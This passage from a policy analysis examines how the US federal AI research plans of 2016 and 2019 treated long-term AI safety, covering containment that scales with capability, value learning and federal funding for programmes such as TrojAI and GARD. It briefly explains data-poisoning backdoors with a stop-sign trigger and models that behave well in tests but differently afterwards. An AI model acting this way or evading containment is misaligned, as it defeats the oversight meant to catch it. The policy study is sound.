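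The 2019 update also calls for safety and security to be part of every stage of a system's life, from design and training data through testing and release to operation and monitoring. This partly fixes a weakness in the 2016 paragraph, which applies confinement only during evaluation, though the update does not make that connection. It argues that more capable systems will probably be more complex, making it increasingly hard to verify that they perform correctly, and that any larger system with an AI component inherits the component's vulnerabilities.

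The 2019 update recommended "borrowing existing practices in safety engineering in other fields", which had learned to deal with the misbehaviour of "non-AI autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". This seems to draw on AAAI's response, which had recommended "studying existing practices in safety engineering in other engineering fields" on the grounds that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of "other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The update does not cite AAAI at this point, but it cites the response twice under Strategy 1. If AAAI's response was the source, the update softened it by changing "loss of control" to "potential misbehavior" and omitting the suggestion about shutting systems down.

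#### Containment that keeps up with capability

The last paragraph of the box is the closest to the 2016 paragraph. In it, the National Science and Technology Council called for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe and secure, and required that these methods "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". It also wanted new metrics, control frameworks and benchmarks for testing the safety of "increasingly powerful systems".

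| | Long-term safety paragraph, 2016 and 2019 | End of the new Strategy 4 box, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Software that rewrites itself | Growing capability and complexity |
| Keeping a system in | Confinement during evaluation | Containment, with no time limit given |
| Designers | Monitors check behaviour against their original goals | Their goals define safe objectives |
| Users | The system infers their values, goals or intentions | Their habits define safe operation |
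| Evaluators | No role beyond evaluation before release | Their understanding defines the safety metrics |
| Formal guarantees | Value frameworks provably resistant to self-modification | None |

The requirement to scale is the main advance on the 2016 plan. A test environment that contains a simple program may not contain one that is good at finding security flaws, and a reviewer who can check ten lines of code may be unable to check ten million. The 2016 plan based the need for long-term safety research on the possibility that systems would modify themselves. The new box bases that need on capability in general, so the research would be worthwhile even if no system ever rewrote itself.

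Some of the wording is less ambitious than the original plan's. People's habits are a poor guide to what is safe. The 2019 update also calls for metrics that evaluators can understand, so that policymakers and the public can judge how safe AI is. That is sensible for current systems, but it gets harder as systems become able to do things that their evaluators can't follow. Elsewhere, the box does call for "provable robustness guarantees", though only against classes of attackers.

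The update's introduction also includes long-term concerns in a list of challenges. Drawing on feedback from the public and agencies, it says that as AI becomes more capable, the country will have to put more emphasis on ensuring that AI's effects are "robustly positive into the future", and it links this to Strategies 1, 3 and 4. The wording resembles Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's agenda for "robust and beneficial" AI, but it is too general to count as a borrowing.

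#### Values and general AI in the other boxes

The Strategy 3 box, on ethics, does not use the term "value alignment", though it would have fitted there. The box discusses trustworthy AI and calls for systems to incorporate ethical, legal and societal concerns through "technical mechanisms such as transparency and explainability". The word "values" appears only in passages about the executive order, which refers to protecting "American values". A transparent system can still have the wrong goal, though transparency would help people notice it.

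In the same box, the 2019 update calls the 2016 plan "prescient" for identifying the research themes of privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and designs for ethical AI. The Strategy 4 box has no similar praise for long-term safety or any of the other research areas it covers.

In new text in the Strategy 1 box, the 2019 update reaffirmed "the long-term goal of general-purpose AI" and said that reaching it would take sustained work beyond machine learning, for instance on commonsense reasoning and planning. The Trump administration thus kept general AI as an aim of federal research. It did not add that such systems might need their own safety research, and Strategy 4 does not refer to this goal.

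### A decision or a default?

The paragraph's survival alone doesn't show whether the officials meant to reaffirm long-term safety as a priority or left the paragraph in because nobody objected to it. They were keeping everything, so it would have stayed even if they had never read it.

The case that the priority was kept deliberately rests mainly on the government's review. Agencies that fund or carry out AI research assessed the plan themselves, separately from the public comments, and three interagency bodies then considered all the input. Parker and Kurose knew the 2016 text, and an official who found the paragraph embarrassing had nearly a year to say so. The printed warning about outdated details covered facts that had changed since 2016, and would have been an unlikely way to reject a research priority.

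However, the public was never asked about the paragraph on long-term safety, and the drafters didn't change even its references. They also reprinted a passage in Strategy 3 that a respondent had specifically asked them to replace. It therefore seems likely that they decided to keep the 2016 plan as a whole, including long-term safety, without considering that priority separately. It is also not quite right to say that the priority survived because nobody objected, since an objection would probably have made no difference.

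The call for containment that scales with capability is better evidence than the reprinted text of what people in government thought in 2019, because someone had to write it and colleagues had to accept it. At least one person involved was thinking about how to control much more powerful systems, and may well have seen the new passage as an update to the old paragraph. If so, the drafters chose to express the concern in terms of capability and containment, and used "recursive self-improvement" and "value-alignment" only in the reprinted text.

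Keeping the paragraph also required no agency to act. According to NSCAI, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, had proposed turning the strategies into specific outcomes, each with a lead agency, and having the Select Committee track progress. The Software & Information Industry Association did not want the plan to mandate research by particular agencies. The update kept the looser arrangement. Under MITRE's proposal, the committee would have had to decide whether long-term safety was an outcome it intended to achieve, and then find an agency willing to lead the work.

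## Did federal money follow?

Federal spending on AI research more than tripled between 2015 and 2024, and agencies spent some of that money on AI safety in a broad sense. Most of the safety work they reported dealt with attacks on AI systems, privacy, or testing particular machines. One of the best-known papers on value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, had federal funding, but the government awarded it before the plan existed. The later programme that best matches the plan's paragraph on long-term safety is one that the National Science Foundation ran with private donors.

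### What would count as an effect of the plan

Total federal spending on AI research is easy to find but shows little about funding for the paragraph's four directions: self-monitoring, confinement during evaluation, value learning, and values that survive self-modification. These are much narrower than AI safety in the broad sense, which covers anything that makes a system more reliable, more secure or easier to inspect, including a test of whether a car's camera recognises pedestrians in fog. Even a grant for work in one of the four directions may not have resulted from the plan.

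The first budget that agencies could have prepared with the 2016 plan in hand was for fiscal year 2019, which began in October 2018. Agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House about a year before the fiscal year starts, so requests for fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017, were due around September 2016, a month before the plan came out. Agencies could have moved sooner by redirecting money they already had.

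A programme from late 2018 could be an effect of the plan, unlike one from 2015. But timing is weak evidence of an effect, because agency officials wrote the plan. An official who already wanted to fund research on tampered training data had reason to include that topic in the plan, and the later programme would then look like a response to it.

The 2019 update makes it even harder to test whether federal money followed, because it set no research agendas for individual agencies. It set only what Michael Kratsios described in his letter as an expectation for the federal portfolio as a whole. A portfolio could meet an expectation about "safety and security" with projects on hacking alone. An agency could fund nothing on value learning without breaking a commitment or having to explain why. Kratsios also wrote that the government must keep re-evaluating its priorities to avoid unnecessarily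 duplicating industry's spending. That supports funding neglected topics, but it left each agency to decide which topics were neglected.

MITRE (2018) had objected to this arrangement before the update came out. It considered the 2016 plan technically accurate but thought that similar wording had limited the plan's effectiveness, leaving the council with a "follow, analyze, and report function". MITRE said the council had achieved the most over the previous 25 years when White House science and budget staff backed its plans while agencies were preparing and carrying out their budgets. It wanted the new plan to direct agencies to support the strategies in their research budgets and to announce that the White House would check their requests closely. Such a rule would have created a record of what, if anything, each agency proposed to do about long-term safety.

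### The totals

The National Science and Technology Council reported about $1.1 billion in federal AI spending for 2015. This was probably a rough count, since no NITRD working group was coordinating it at the time. MITRE estimated that spending had reached just over $1.5 billion by 2018, based on a White House statement that it had grown by more than 40%.

Regular reporting of federal AI funding began with the budget request for fiscal year 2020. According to NITRD, the executive order of February 2019 required a standard way of counting, so officials created a budget category for AI and also began to count the AI work that agencies report elsewhere. The latest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress. For 2024, agencies reported $2.237 billion in the AI category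 and $1.674 billion of AI work in other categories, about $3.9 billion in total.

| Year | Federal AI research | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $1.1 billion | Count in the 2016 plan |
| 2018 | just over $1.5 billion | MITRE's estimate |
| 2023 | $3.1 billion | Actual, without supplemental funds |
| 2024 | $3.9 billion | Actual, with supplemental funds |
| 2025 | $4.2 billion | Estimate from enacted appropriations, with supplemental funds |
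| 2026 | $2.8 billion | President's request |

On these figures, spending in 2024 was about 3.5 times that of 2015, not adjusted for inflation. Some of the increase may come from changes in how spending was counted. NITRD's earlier figure for 2024, based on the enacted budget, was about $3.0 billion, roughly $900 million less than its later one. NITRD also says its series covers non-defence research, although its chart for 2025 includes several Defense Department offices. The 2026 supplement clearly includes defence, and its total for 2024 falls to about $3.1 billion without DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department.

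Much of this research has little to do with AI safety in any sense. The National Institutes of Health alone accounted for about $1.27 billion in 2024, almost a third of the total, and three quarters of its share was AI work inside other categories, mostly the management and analysis of large datasets. A hospital study that uses machine learning to read scans counts toward the AI research total even if no one involved is studying AI itself.

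Government was also a smaller funder than the totals suggest. In 2018 MITRE compared its estimate of federal spending with about $6 billion of American venture capital investment in AI in 2017, and concluded that the government was neither the intellectual leader in AI research nor its main sponsor. The comparison is loose, since start-ups spend their investors' money on sales as well as research. But it suggests, in line with the plan's reasoning, that federal money was likely to matter most for topics that companies ignored.

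### Looking for safety in the budget

The NITRD budget has no separate category for safety. The National Science and Technology Council divides it into twelve categories, including AI, robotics, cybersecurity and privacy, software quality, and human interaction with computers. Within AI, it describes six focus areas but gives no amounts for them. The closest to safety is "security and resilience". NITRD says the accounts align with the strategies in the 2019 update, but the published tables divide the money by agency and budget category, so readers cannot work out how much went to Strategy 4 or any of its five research areas.

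One of NITRD's examples of what belongs in the AI category comes close to the plan's concerns. It is research on cybersecurity problems unique to AI, such as the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals". The plan's term for flawed goals is goal misspecification. But the example assumes that someone is exploiting the flaw, while the plan's drafters were worried about goals that go wrong without any attacker.

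Value learning would be especially hard to find in these accounts. Research on robots belongs in the robotics category, and broad questions about how people and machines interact belong in another. Suppose one team develops a method for inferring what a person wants and tests it on a robot arm, while another team tests the same method in simulation. The first team's grant might count as robotics and the second's as AI. The total for either category would then leave out one of the grants and include many unrelated projects.

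NITRD can report spending on a single topic when there is demand for it. The 2026 supplement has a separate table for advanced wireless research, which received $363 million in 2024. Congress required regular reporting on the National AI Research Institutes, university-based centres that several agencies fund together, so NITRD reports that they received $118.5 million in 2023. NITRD could publish a similar table for AI safety, but agencies would first have to agree on what counts. They might well disagree about whether to count a defence against hackers together with a study of self-modifying software.

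The totals are also too coarse to reveal a small programme indirectly. A $10 million programme would be about a quarter of 1% of federal AI research funding in 2024, and the two official figures for that year differ by roughly 90 times the programme's cost.

IARPA started two of the three research programmes that the 2019 update lists under Strategy 4. It takes part in NITRD but has no row in the supplement's budget tables for 2024 to 2026, so those tables do not show what, if anything, it spent on AI safety in those years.

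### The programmes listed in 2019

The National Science and Technology Council gave each strategy in the 2019 update a list of recent agency programmes. The list for Strategy 4 has five items:

- guidance from the Department of Transportation on automated vehicles (October 2018);
- SAILS, short for Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems, from IARPA (December 2018);
- TrojAI, or Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, also from IARPA (December 2018);
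- GARD, or Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, from DARPA (February 2019);
- a Defense Department commitment to "leading in military ethics and AI safety".

Two of the five, the transport guidance and the Defense Department's commitment, are not research programmes. The guidance set out principles for bringing automated vehicles onto the roads safely, and by May 2019 fourteen companies had published voluntary assessments of how they would build safety into their designs and tests. This is useful, but companies were doing the work, and the guidance concerned vehicles rather than the science of controlling AI. The Defense Department's commitment was one of five actions in a strategy for adopting AI faster, and the update names no programme or funding for the commitment.

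The remaining three deal with attacks. GARD develops defences against inputs altered to fool a machine learning model. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), it also produced a virtual test environment, a software toolbox, a dataset for comparing defences, and training materials, all of which outside researchers can use. This may be why the report lists GARD under Strategy 5, on shared resources, and not under safety.

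TrojAI looks for hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. Suppose someone adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to a training set and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads those with the sticker. If one sign in 10,000 has such a sticker by chance, a test on 1,000 signs has about a 90% chance of including none (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90), so the model will probably pass. An attacker can make detection even less likely by choosing a trigger that never occurs by accident. NIST runs a public challenge for IARPA in which researchers try to detect models trained on contaminated data.

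The update names SAILS as one of three programmes against "a range of attacks" but says little else about it. GARD deals with adversarial examples and TrojAI with data poisoning, so SAILS presumably covered model inversion, the only other kind of attack listed at the start of the Strategy 4 box.

None of the three fits any of the paragraph's four directions. TrojAI comes closest to the concern behind them. A model that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards is dangerous whether an attacker planted the behaviour or it arose by accident in training, and a method for detecting planted behaviour might help with the accidental kind. But TrojAI examines a finished model for signs of tampering, while the paragraph called for monitors that would check a system against its designers' goals as the system changed.

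In its paragraph on security, Strategy 4 of the 2016 plan also called for research on attacks specific to machine learning. Two programmes on the subject followed in December 2018 and a third in February 2019, all within the first fiscal year for which agencies could have budgeted after the plan came out. The update lists no new programme for long-term safety over the same period.

This could mean that agencies took up the part of Strategy 4 that suited them, but it doesn't show that the plan prompted them to. Researchers had been demonstrating such attacks for years, and intelligence and military agencies already had reason to protect their systems from enemies. Officials from both DARPA and IARPA were on the task force and may have known what their agencies wanted to fund next.

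### What the progress reports recorded

Agencies have twice published accounts of what they did under the plans. OSTP released the first, covering 2016 to 2019, in November 2019. MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds* counted 23 agencies in it and quoted its description of the activities as "highlights" that offer "a glimpse" of federal work. Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019) called the section on ethics "far from specific". For instance, the Department of Homeland Security called bias and fairness priority issues but didn't explain how that affected its research.

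C4ISRNET, which ran the same article, described several of the projects in more detail. In one, researchers funded by the National Science Foundation broke through several of the defences that others had built to protect neural networks. OSTP concluded that "AI security will be a long-lasting problem". In another, DARPA's explainable AI programme produced a system that identified a bird as a downy woodpecker and explained why in English, citing its black and white body and the red spot on its crown. These projects belong to the security and explainability parts of Strategy 4.

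An Energy Department cybersecurity project used AI to detect anomalies with fewer false alarms. This is different from self-monitoring, in which an AI system checks its own behaviour against its designers' goals, though the two look a little alike.

The example most relevant to value alignment was presented as research on fairness. Researchers funded by the National Science Foundation studied rules meant to make automated decisions fair, and found that such rules generally did not improve people's well-being over time and could harm them. For example, a lender might approve more loans for a disadvantaged group to satisfy a fairness rule, and leave members of that group worse off if many could not repay. This is another case of goal misspecification, because the rule poorly captures what its designers wanted. So the government was funding research on that problem in present-day systems.

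OSTP also repeated the case for public funding, arguing that the vast majority of industry research focused on near-term applications, while the government invested in high-risk, long-term work. The safety examples in the press coverage, at least, concern systems people were already using or could soon use.

#### The 2020–2024 report

The second report, published in July 2024, follows the strategies of the 2023 plan. A table marks which of 21 agencies and offices contributed to each strategy. Eleven contributed to safety and security, compared with eighteen to long-term AI research. A mark means only "some level of effort", so a large programme and a single project get the same mark.

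DARPA's entry under Strategy 4 describes tools for detecting manipulated video and a system that warns landing aircraft of objects on or near a runway. The entries for the other ten bodies do not use the terms "value alignment", "value learning" or "long-term safety". Much of their work is about privacy. For example, the Energy Department's Office of Science reported on ways to train AI on shared data without exposing it, and the National Institutes of Health reported on secure computing for sensitive medical records. Homeland Security was studying attacks on AI systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported a public consultation on AI audits that drew 1,476 comments.

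Several agencies were working on tests and proofs. The Defense Department was building a tool to check how well image classifiers perform when conditions change. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons was developing mathematical foundations for verifying AI results. NASA had applied formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, to parts of many autonomous systems. NASA's methods are related to the paragraph's last direction, which also involves proof. But proving something about software that stays the same is much easier than proving that a system will keep its values when it rewrites itself.

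DARPA's runway system illustrates why proof is attractive. In eight test flights it gave no false alarms and missed nothing. A system that failed on 31% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05), so eight clean flights alone can't rule out a high failure rate. Each flight probably gave the system several chances to make a mistake, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Even so, showing by testing alone that failures occur less than once in 10,000 flights would take about 30,000 flights without a failure.

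The report also describes the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to support the safe development and use of AI, and a consortium of more than 200 members that was to help develop tools for measuring AI safety. The institute made safety an explicit task of a federal body. A method for testing powerful systems could help confine them during evaluation. The entry does not mention self-modifying systems or describe research in any of the four directions.

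These silences are some evidence that the agencies had no programmes on value alignment, since an agency with one would have had good reason to mention it in a report on how it had carried out the plan. They are much weaker evidence about individual grants. The National Science and Technology Council did not intend the report to be exhaustive and left out some smaller, cross-sector and classified activities, so a university project supporting one professor and two students could easily be missing.

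### Federal money in a value-learning paper

Another way to look for federal money is to start from the research and see who paid for it. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats value learning as a joint task for a person and a robot, is a good place to begin. Its acknowledgements name these supporters:

- DARPA's programme on Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, known as SIMPLEX;
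- a contract with the Defense Sciences Office, which is part of DARPA;
- the Future of Life Institute;
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI;
- the Berkeley Deep Drive Center.

The first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation. The first two items may refer to the same money.

Federal funds therefore supported research on one of the paragraph's four directions, but the plan did not cause that funding. In federal numbering, the 15 in the contract number, N66001-15-2-4048, stands for the fiscal year of the award. Fiscal year 2015 ended on 30 September 2015, more than a year before the White House released the plan. The paper first appeared in June 2016, when the task force was just starting work.

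The government also probably did not set out to fund value alignment. Judging by its name, SIMPLEX was meant to help scientists make discoveries in complicated subjects, and the researchers seem to have used it to support work on how robots learn what people want. A graduate fellowship supports a promising student, who largely chooses the topic. The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, were explicitly interested in value alignment. The acknowledgements list no amounts, so each funder's share is unknown.

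This example shows that the government funded some of this research, and that researchers had found the money without the plan's help. Because they could presumably have gone on doing so, any later federal grants on value learning are not necessarily an effect of the plan.

It also shows how easily a search can miss this kind of funding. Someone searching DARPA's budget for "value alignment" would overlook a programme on scientific discovery. The same may be true of other awards, particularly in robotics, where researchers study how a machine can adapt to its user's aims because people have to work alongside it. One paper isn't enough to show how common this was.

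### A programme shared with private donors

The best candidate for a federal programme on long-term AI safety and value alignment is the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. A "learning-enabled" system has some part that learns from data, such as a drone that improves its flying with practice. In the 2020–2024 report, the National Science and Technology Council describes the programme as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation that has long funded work on risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures is the foundation that supplied most of its money.

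The programme funds basic research towards systems that researchers can show, with "high levels of confidence", to be safe. Anyone who claims that a system meets a safety specification must provide rigorous evidence, meaning analysis supported by experiments, mathematical proof, or both.

Suppose the drone must never fly lower than ten metres above a crowd. A test of today's version shows only that this version obeys the rule. A proof that every update the drone can make will respect the limit would be much more useful, and it resembles the paragraph's call for values that are provably resistant to self-modification. Unlike values, though, a height limit is a single rule that engineers can write down. A drone could obey it perfectly and still pursue a goal its designers never intended.

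The programme's fit with the other directions varies too:

| Direction in the paragraph | How the programme's stated scope relates to it |
|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Good fit, if the monitor helps to guarantee a stated safety property |
| Confinement during evaluation | Partial fit, since evidence of safety requires evaluation, but containment is not a stated aim |
| Value learning | Weak fit, because the programme starts from a specification and value learning is for goals that people can't easily specify |
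| Values that survive self-modification | Similar methods, but the guarantee covers safety rules and not a system's values |

A specific project could match the plan's paragraph on long-term safety more closely than the table suggests. For example, researchers might propose to learn a safety specification from people's behaviour and then prove that a system meets it. But the description does not mention value learning or recursive self-improvement, and it would fit the plan's paragraph on verification and validation at least as well.

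The private partners make it harder to credit the plan with the programme. The foundation's officials may have wanted such a programme because successive plans had called for safety research, or the donors may have proposed it, or both sides may have been responding to rapid progress in AI. Even if the donors proposed it, the plan could have mattered because it let officials point out that the White House had already named the subject as a priority.

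Private funding for AI safety came earlier. The Future of Life Institute was already making grants in 2015. Donors do not need to profit from the research they fund, so they could fill some of the gap that the 2016 plan expected companies to leave. In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, donors funded research jointly with the government, which had the staff and procedures to review proposals from universities across the country.

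The foundation also supports AI safety through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, one of its largest programmes. The programme is not specifically about AI, but it pays for projects ranging from detecting deepfakes to reducing the false statements that language models make. It aims to protect computer systems and their users, so it is less closely connected to the paragraph.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

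The 2026 budget supplement describes the government's current interest in AI safety as "security and resilience". Agencies are funding research on the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, and on defences against cyber threats and the manipulation of models. Interpretability means being able to work out why a system does what it does, while controllability and steerability concern whether people can direct it. This research could help with self-monitoring and with correcting a system whose goals have gone wrong. The National Science and Technology Council lists these topics but does not say how much funding any of them receives.

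The president requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026, a third less than the $4.2 billion estimated for 2025. The request for all NITRD research also fell by a third, so AI as a whole was cut as deeply as other NITRD research, although the core AI category fell by less (22%).

The National Science Foundation's budget probably matters most for university grants. Under the request, its AI research funding would fall 42%, from about $890 million to about $517 million. DARPA's core AI research funding would fall by a quarter, from $324 million to $242 million. At NIST, which set up the AI Safety Institute, AI research funding would stay close to its 2025 level, at about $54 million. That sum covers all of NIST's reported AI research, including work on standards and measurement, so it is an upper limit on the request for safety research there.

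A president's request is a proposal to Congress, and the council warns that its 2026 figures may differ from final spending. It also notes that agencies usually spend more than they request in high-priority areas, and attributes the rest of the reduction to a search for savings. If Congress accepted the cuts, safety researchers would compete with other AI researchers for less grant money, none of it reserved for safety.

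## Why did the research plan take up what the policy report set aside?

In 2016, officials set long-term AI risk aside as a basis for policy but still supported research on it. They recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed" in the same paragraph of the policy report in which they played down superintelligence. The task force that wrote the research plan was told to focus on work that industry would neglect, and safety problems that might be decades away fit that description well. But the task force did not explain why it chose this topic, so any account of its motives is partly conjecture.

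### The argument in the policy report

The National Science and Technology Council covered superintelligence in four paragraphs of the policy report. It described a worst case in which an intelligence explosion would leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It contrasted this with the view, held by many researchers, that AI would develop into safe helpers and teammates. The council added in a footnote that such an explosion might not be possible, and that machine intelligence could keep improving gradually after it passed the human level.

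The council's Committee on Technology concluded that these fears "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Researchers had tried for many years to reach general AI by extending narrow systems and had made little progress.

The other reason was that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, the government should fund research on the longer term and deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, which would also prepare it for worse ones. The committee accepted that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but objected to making it the main driver of AI policy.

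### Obama's remarks in Wired

President Obama took a similar line in a *Wired* conversation about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, Obama had agreed to guest-edit the magazine's November 2016 issue and picked Ito for the conversation. It appeared online on 12 October, the date on the policy report's cover letter.

In remarks quoted in Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars*, Obama distinguished specialised AI from the generalised AI of science fiction, in which computers "eventually conclude that we're not all that useful". He had the impression from talking with his top science advisers that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away".

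Obama told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*. He wanted them to worry about hostile groups breaking into computer systems, which he thought was not very different from the cybersecurity work they already did. In excerpts in Futurism's *Obama*, he also said that most people worried about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity.

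But Obama also saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show that general intelligence was approaching. In a passage that MIRI quoted, he said that if it was three or five decades away, future generations "are going to be able to see it coming" and work out what to do.

These remarks show that Obama shared the policy report's view, but they are not independent support for it, because he was relying on his science advisers, and the most senior of them, John Holdren, had signed the report's cover letter. The remarks also reveal the report's unstated assumption that the warning signs will appear early enough for people to respond.

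### Would the same policies be right either way?

If the committee's second reason is correct, the government can act without first settling a dispute about the future of AI. But this applies only to measures worth taking whichever side of the dispute is right. The table applies this test to five measures.

| Measure | If the fears are justified | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Fix security, privacy and safety problems in current AI | Worth doing, partly as practice | Worth doing |
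| Fund research on monitoring, confinement and value learning | Urgent | Worth doing, for the sake of ordinary products |
| Fund research on proving that values survive self-modification | Urgent | Of little practical use |
| Watch for milestones on the way to general AI | Essential as a warning | Useful for economic planning |
| Prepare controls on extremely capable systems years ahead | Worth doing | Largely wasted effort |

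The committee was right about current problems and about much safety research. The two cases differ on proofs about self-modification and on preparing controls early.

Whether a government expects superintelligence could also affect its research budget. A government that expected it might spend $500 million a year on confinement, while one that did not might spend $5 million so that researchers could test ordinary software safely. Both would be following the policy of funding confinement research, but the larger budget would buy much more preparation.

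#### Watching for milestones

To track progress in AI, the National Science and Technology Council recommended that its machine learning subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones, that the government watch for the same milestones in other countries, and that companies tell the government when they were likely to reach one soon.

This partly answers the objection, because it would give officials some warning if the fears proved justified. But the arrangement depended on companies volunteering information, and the council noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow. The council also did not suggest what the government should do when someone reached a milestone.

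The subcommittee was also temporary. Its charter ran from May 2016 to the end of July 2017, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group. It continued past that date and later helped update the research plan, but a charter of less than fifteen months was a weak basis for monitoring a technology that the subcommittee's members thought was decades away.

#### Time to prepare

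Waiting for warning signs is safe only if they appear early enough to leave time to prepare. Suppose researchers need 15 years to develop dependable methods of confinement, and clear signs of general AI appear five years before it arrives. A government that waited for those signs to fund the research would have the methods ten years after general AI arrived.

The figure of 15 years is plausible. Researchers told officials in 2016 that major advances in computer science had taken at least that long to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The research plan cited the World Wide Web and deep learning, which both had foundations in the 1960s and needed more than thirty years of further work. These examples concern useful technologies in general, and safety methods might take more or less time. Some safety research may also have to wait until the design of advanced systems is clearer,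 as one of Yudkowsky's readers had argued about proofs for self-modifying agents.

Obama's confidence in future generations therefore depends on earlier research. Those generations may well see general AI coming, but they will be much better able to respond if they already have methods that work.

#### How far the report had already answered this

The committee itself recommended long-term research, which resolves much of the problem. It wrote that the right policies were "almost exactly" the same whether or not the fears were justified. Research that is valuable mainly if they are justified can be the exception. The council also quoted all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the policy report, and recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering.

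MIRI called the result "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. The praise is meaningful because MIRI considered superintelligence a serious danger and had good reason to protest if it thought the White House was dismissing the subject. But MIRI also had reasons to be pleased, since it had asked for such research in its comments and the council, as MIRI noted, had cited one of its papers on the history of AI forecasts.

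The same-policies argument is therefore a good reason to start with present-day problems but a weak one for stopping there. The committee did not use it to oppose long-term research, though a reader who saw only the phrase "little impact on current policy" could easily miss that.

### How well has "decades" held up?

The forecast was less secure than the policy report's main text suggests, even on the evidence the council cited. Holdren and Smith wrote in their letter that machines were very unlikely to match people across the board within twenty years, or by 2036. But the council also cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 50% or more. Someone who gave it a 50% chance by 2040 but thought it very unlikely by 2036 (say, 5%) would have had to place most of that chance in the last four years.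 The earliest expert estimates, given in a footnote, were for 2030, 14 years away at the time.

The council knew that such forecasts were unreliable. It cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and another that found most predictions made since 1950 had placed general AI about twenty years in the future. Its example of excessive optimism was a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that computers would win at chess within ten years, which instead took forty.

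But experts had also been too cautious. The council reported that specialists were surprised by how quickly image recognition had improved. The best programs in one contest cut their error rate from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. The experts' poor forecasting record is a reason to doubt any date they predict, including a distant one.

Another way to judge the forecast in 2026 is to use the milestones that researchers suggested to the council as signs of approaching general AI:

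- *Success at broader, less structured tasks.* The example was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning. On computers, at least, AI agents now carry out long and loosely specified jobs, such as writing and revising software.
- *Unification of methods.* Researchers would find a single method for problems that had needed several. Large neural networks of broadly the same kind now handle text, images and computer code.
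- *Transfer learning.* A system would apply what it had learned in one task to others. The example was a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single language model now does all of these.

AI has thus passed many of the milestones these researchers expected on the way to general AI, ten years into a period that the council thought would last for decades. The twenty-year forecast runs until 2036, and the milestones were only meant as signs. But by 2026 the argument from timing was much weaker, and the recommendation to start research early had held up better. Officials who had relied on the timing argument would have had less time to prepare than they expected.

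### Five explanations for the paragraph

The policy report left room for research on long-term safety, but that alone doesn't explain why the plan included it. At least five explanations are possible, and they can all be true, because somebody had to propose the topic, it had to suit the plan's purpose, and reviewers had to allow it.

#### Industry was unlikely to pay for it

The best-documented explanation for including the topic in the plan is that the drafters' task was to focus on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. In the plan, the National Science and Technology Council applied this to "timeframes" as well as subjects, and noted that many long-term research challenges "will not have clear near-term profit drivers".

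Suppose a research project costs $10 million today and will produce benefits of $100 million in 25 years. A company that discounts the future at 7% a year values those benefits at about $18 million today. If competitors and the public will get three quarters of them, the company's share is worth less than $5 million, so it won't fund the project. A government that counts everyone's benefits and uses a discount rate of 3% values them at about $48 million, so it should fund it.

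The policy report makes the same case for basic research in general. It cites economic studies suggesting that countries spend only a quarter to a half of what would be best for growth on research, and recommends that the government prioritize basic and long-term AI research. In the interview excerpts from ETCentric, Obama also argued that the government had to help fund AI if the technology was to reflect the values of a diverse community. He put federal AI spending at "probably less than a billion" dollars a year, slightly below the official count.

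This reasoning fits some parts of the long-term safety paragraph better than others. Companies had commercial reasons to work on value learning, and researchers at Google and OpenAI had just published *Concrete Problems*. Nobody was selling self-modifying software in 2016, so it is much harder to see why a company would have paid for proofs about it.

The remit also doesn't explain why the drafters picked this topic from the many that industry neglected. They never explicitly applied the underinvestment argument to long-term safety. The instruction is documented, but its influence on this paragraph is a reasonable inference.

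#### Listing it committed no money

Adding a topic to the plan did not take money from another, because the plan set no budgets and let each agency choose its own priorities. An official who doubted that software would ever rewrite itself therefore had little to lose by agreeing to a paragraph about it.

Many of the policy report's more than twenty recommendations named the body that should act, such as the Department of Transportation or the subcommittee itself. If the report had called superintelligence a pressing policy concern, readers would have expected a recommendation naming who should deal with it. The research plan's paragraph on long-term safety, by contrast, did not assign a task to anyone.

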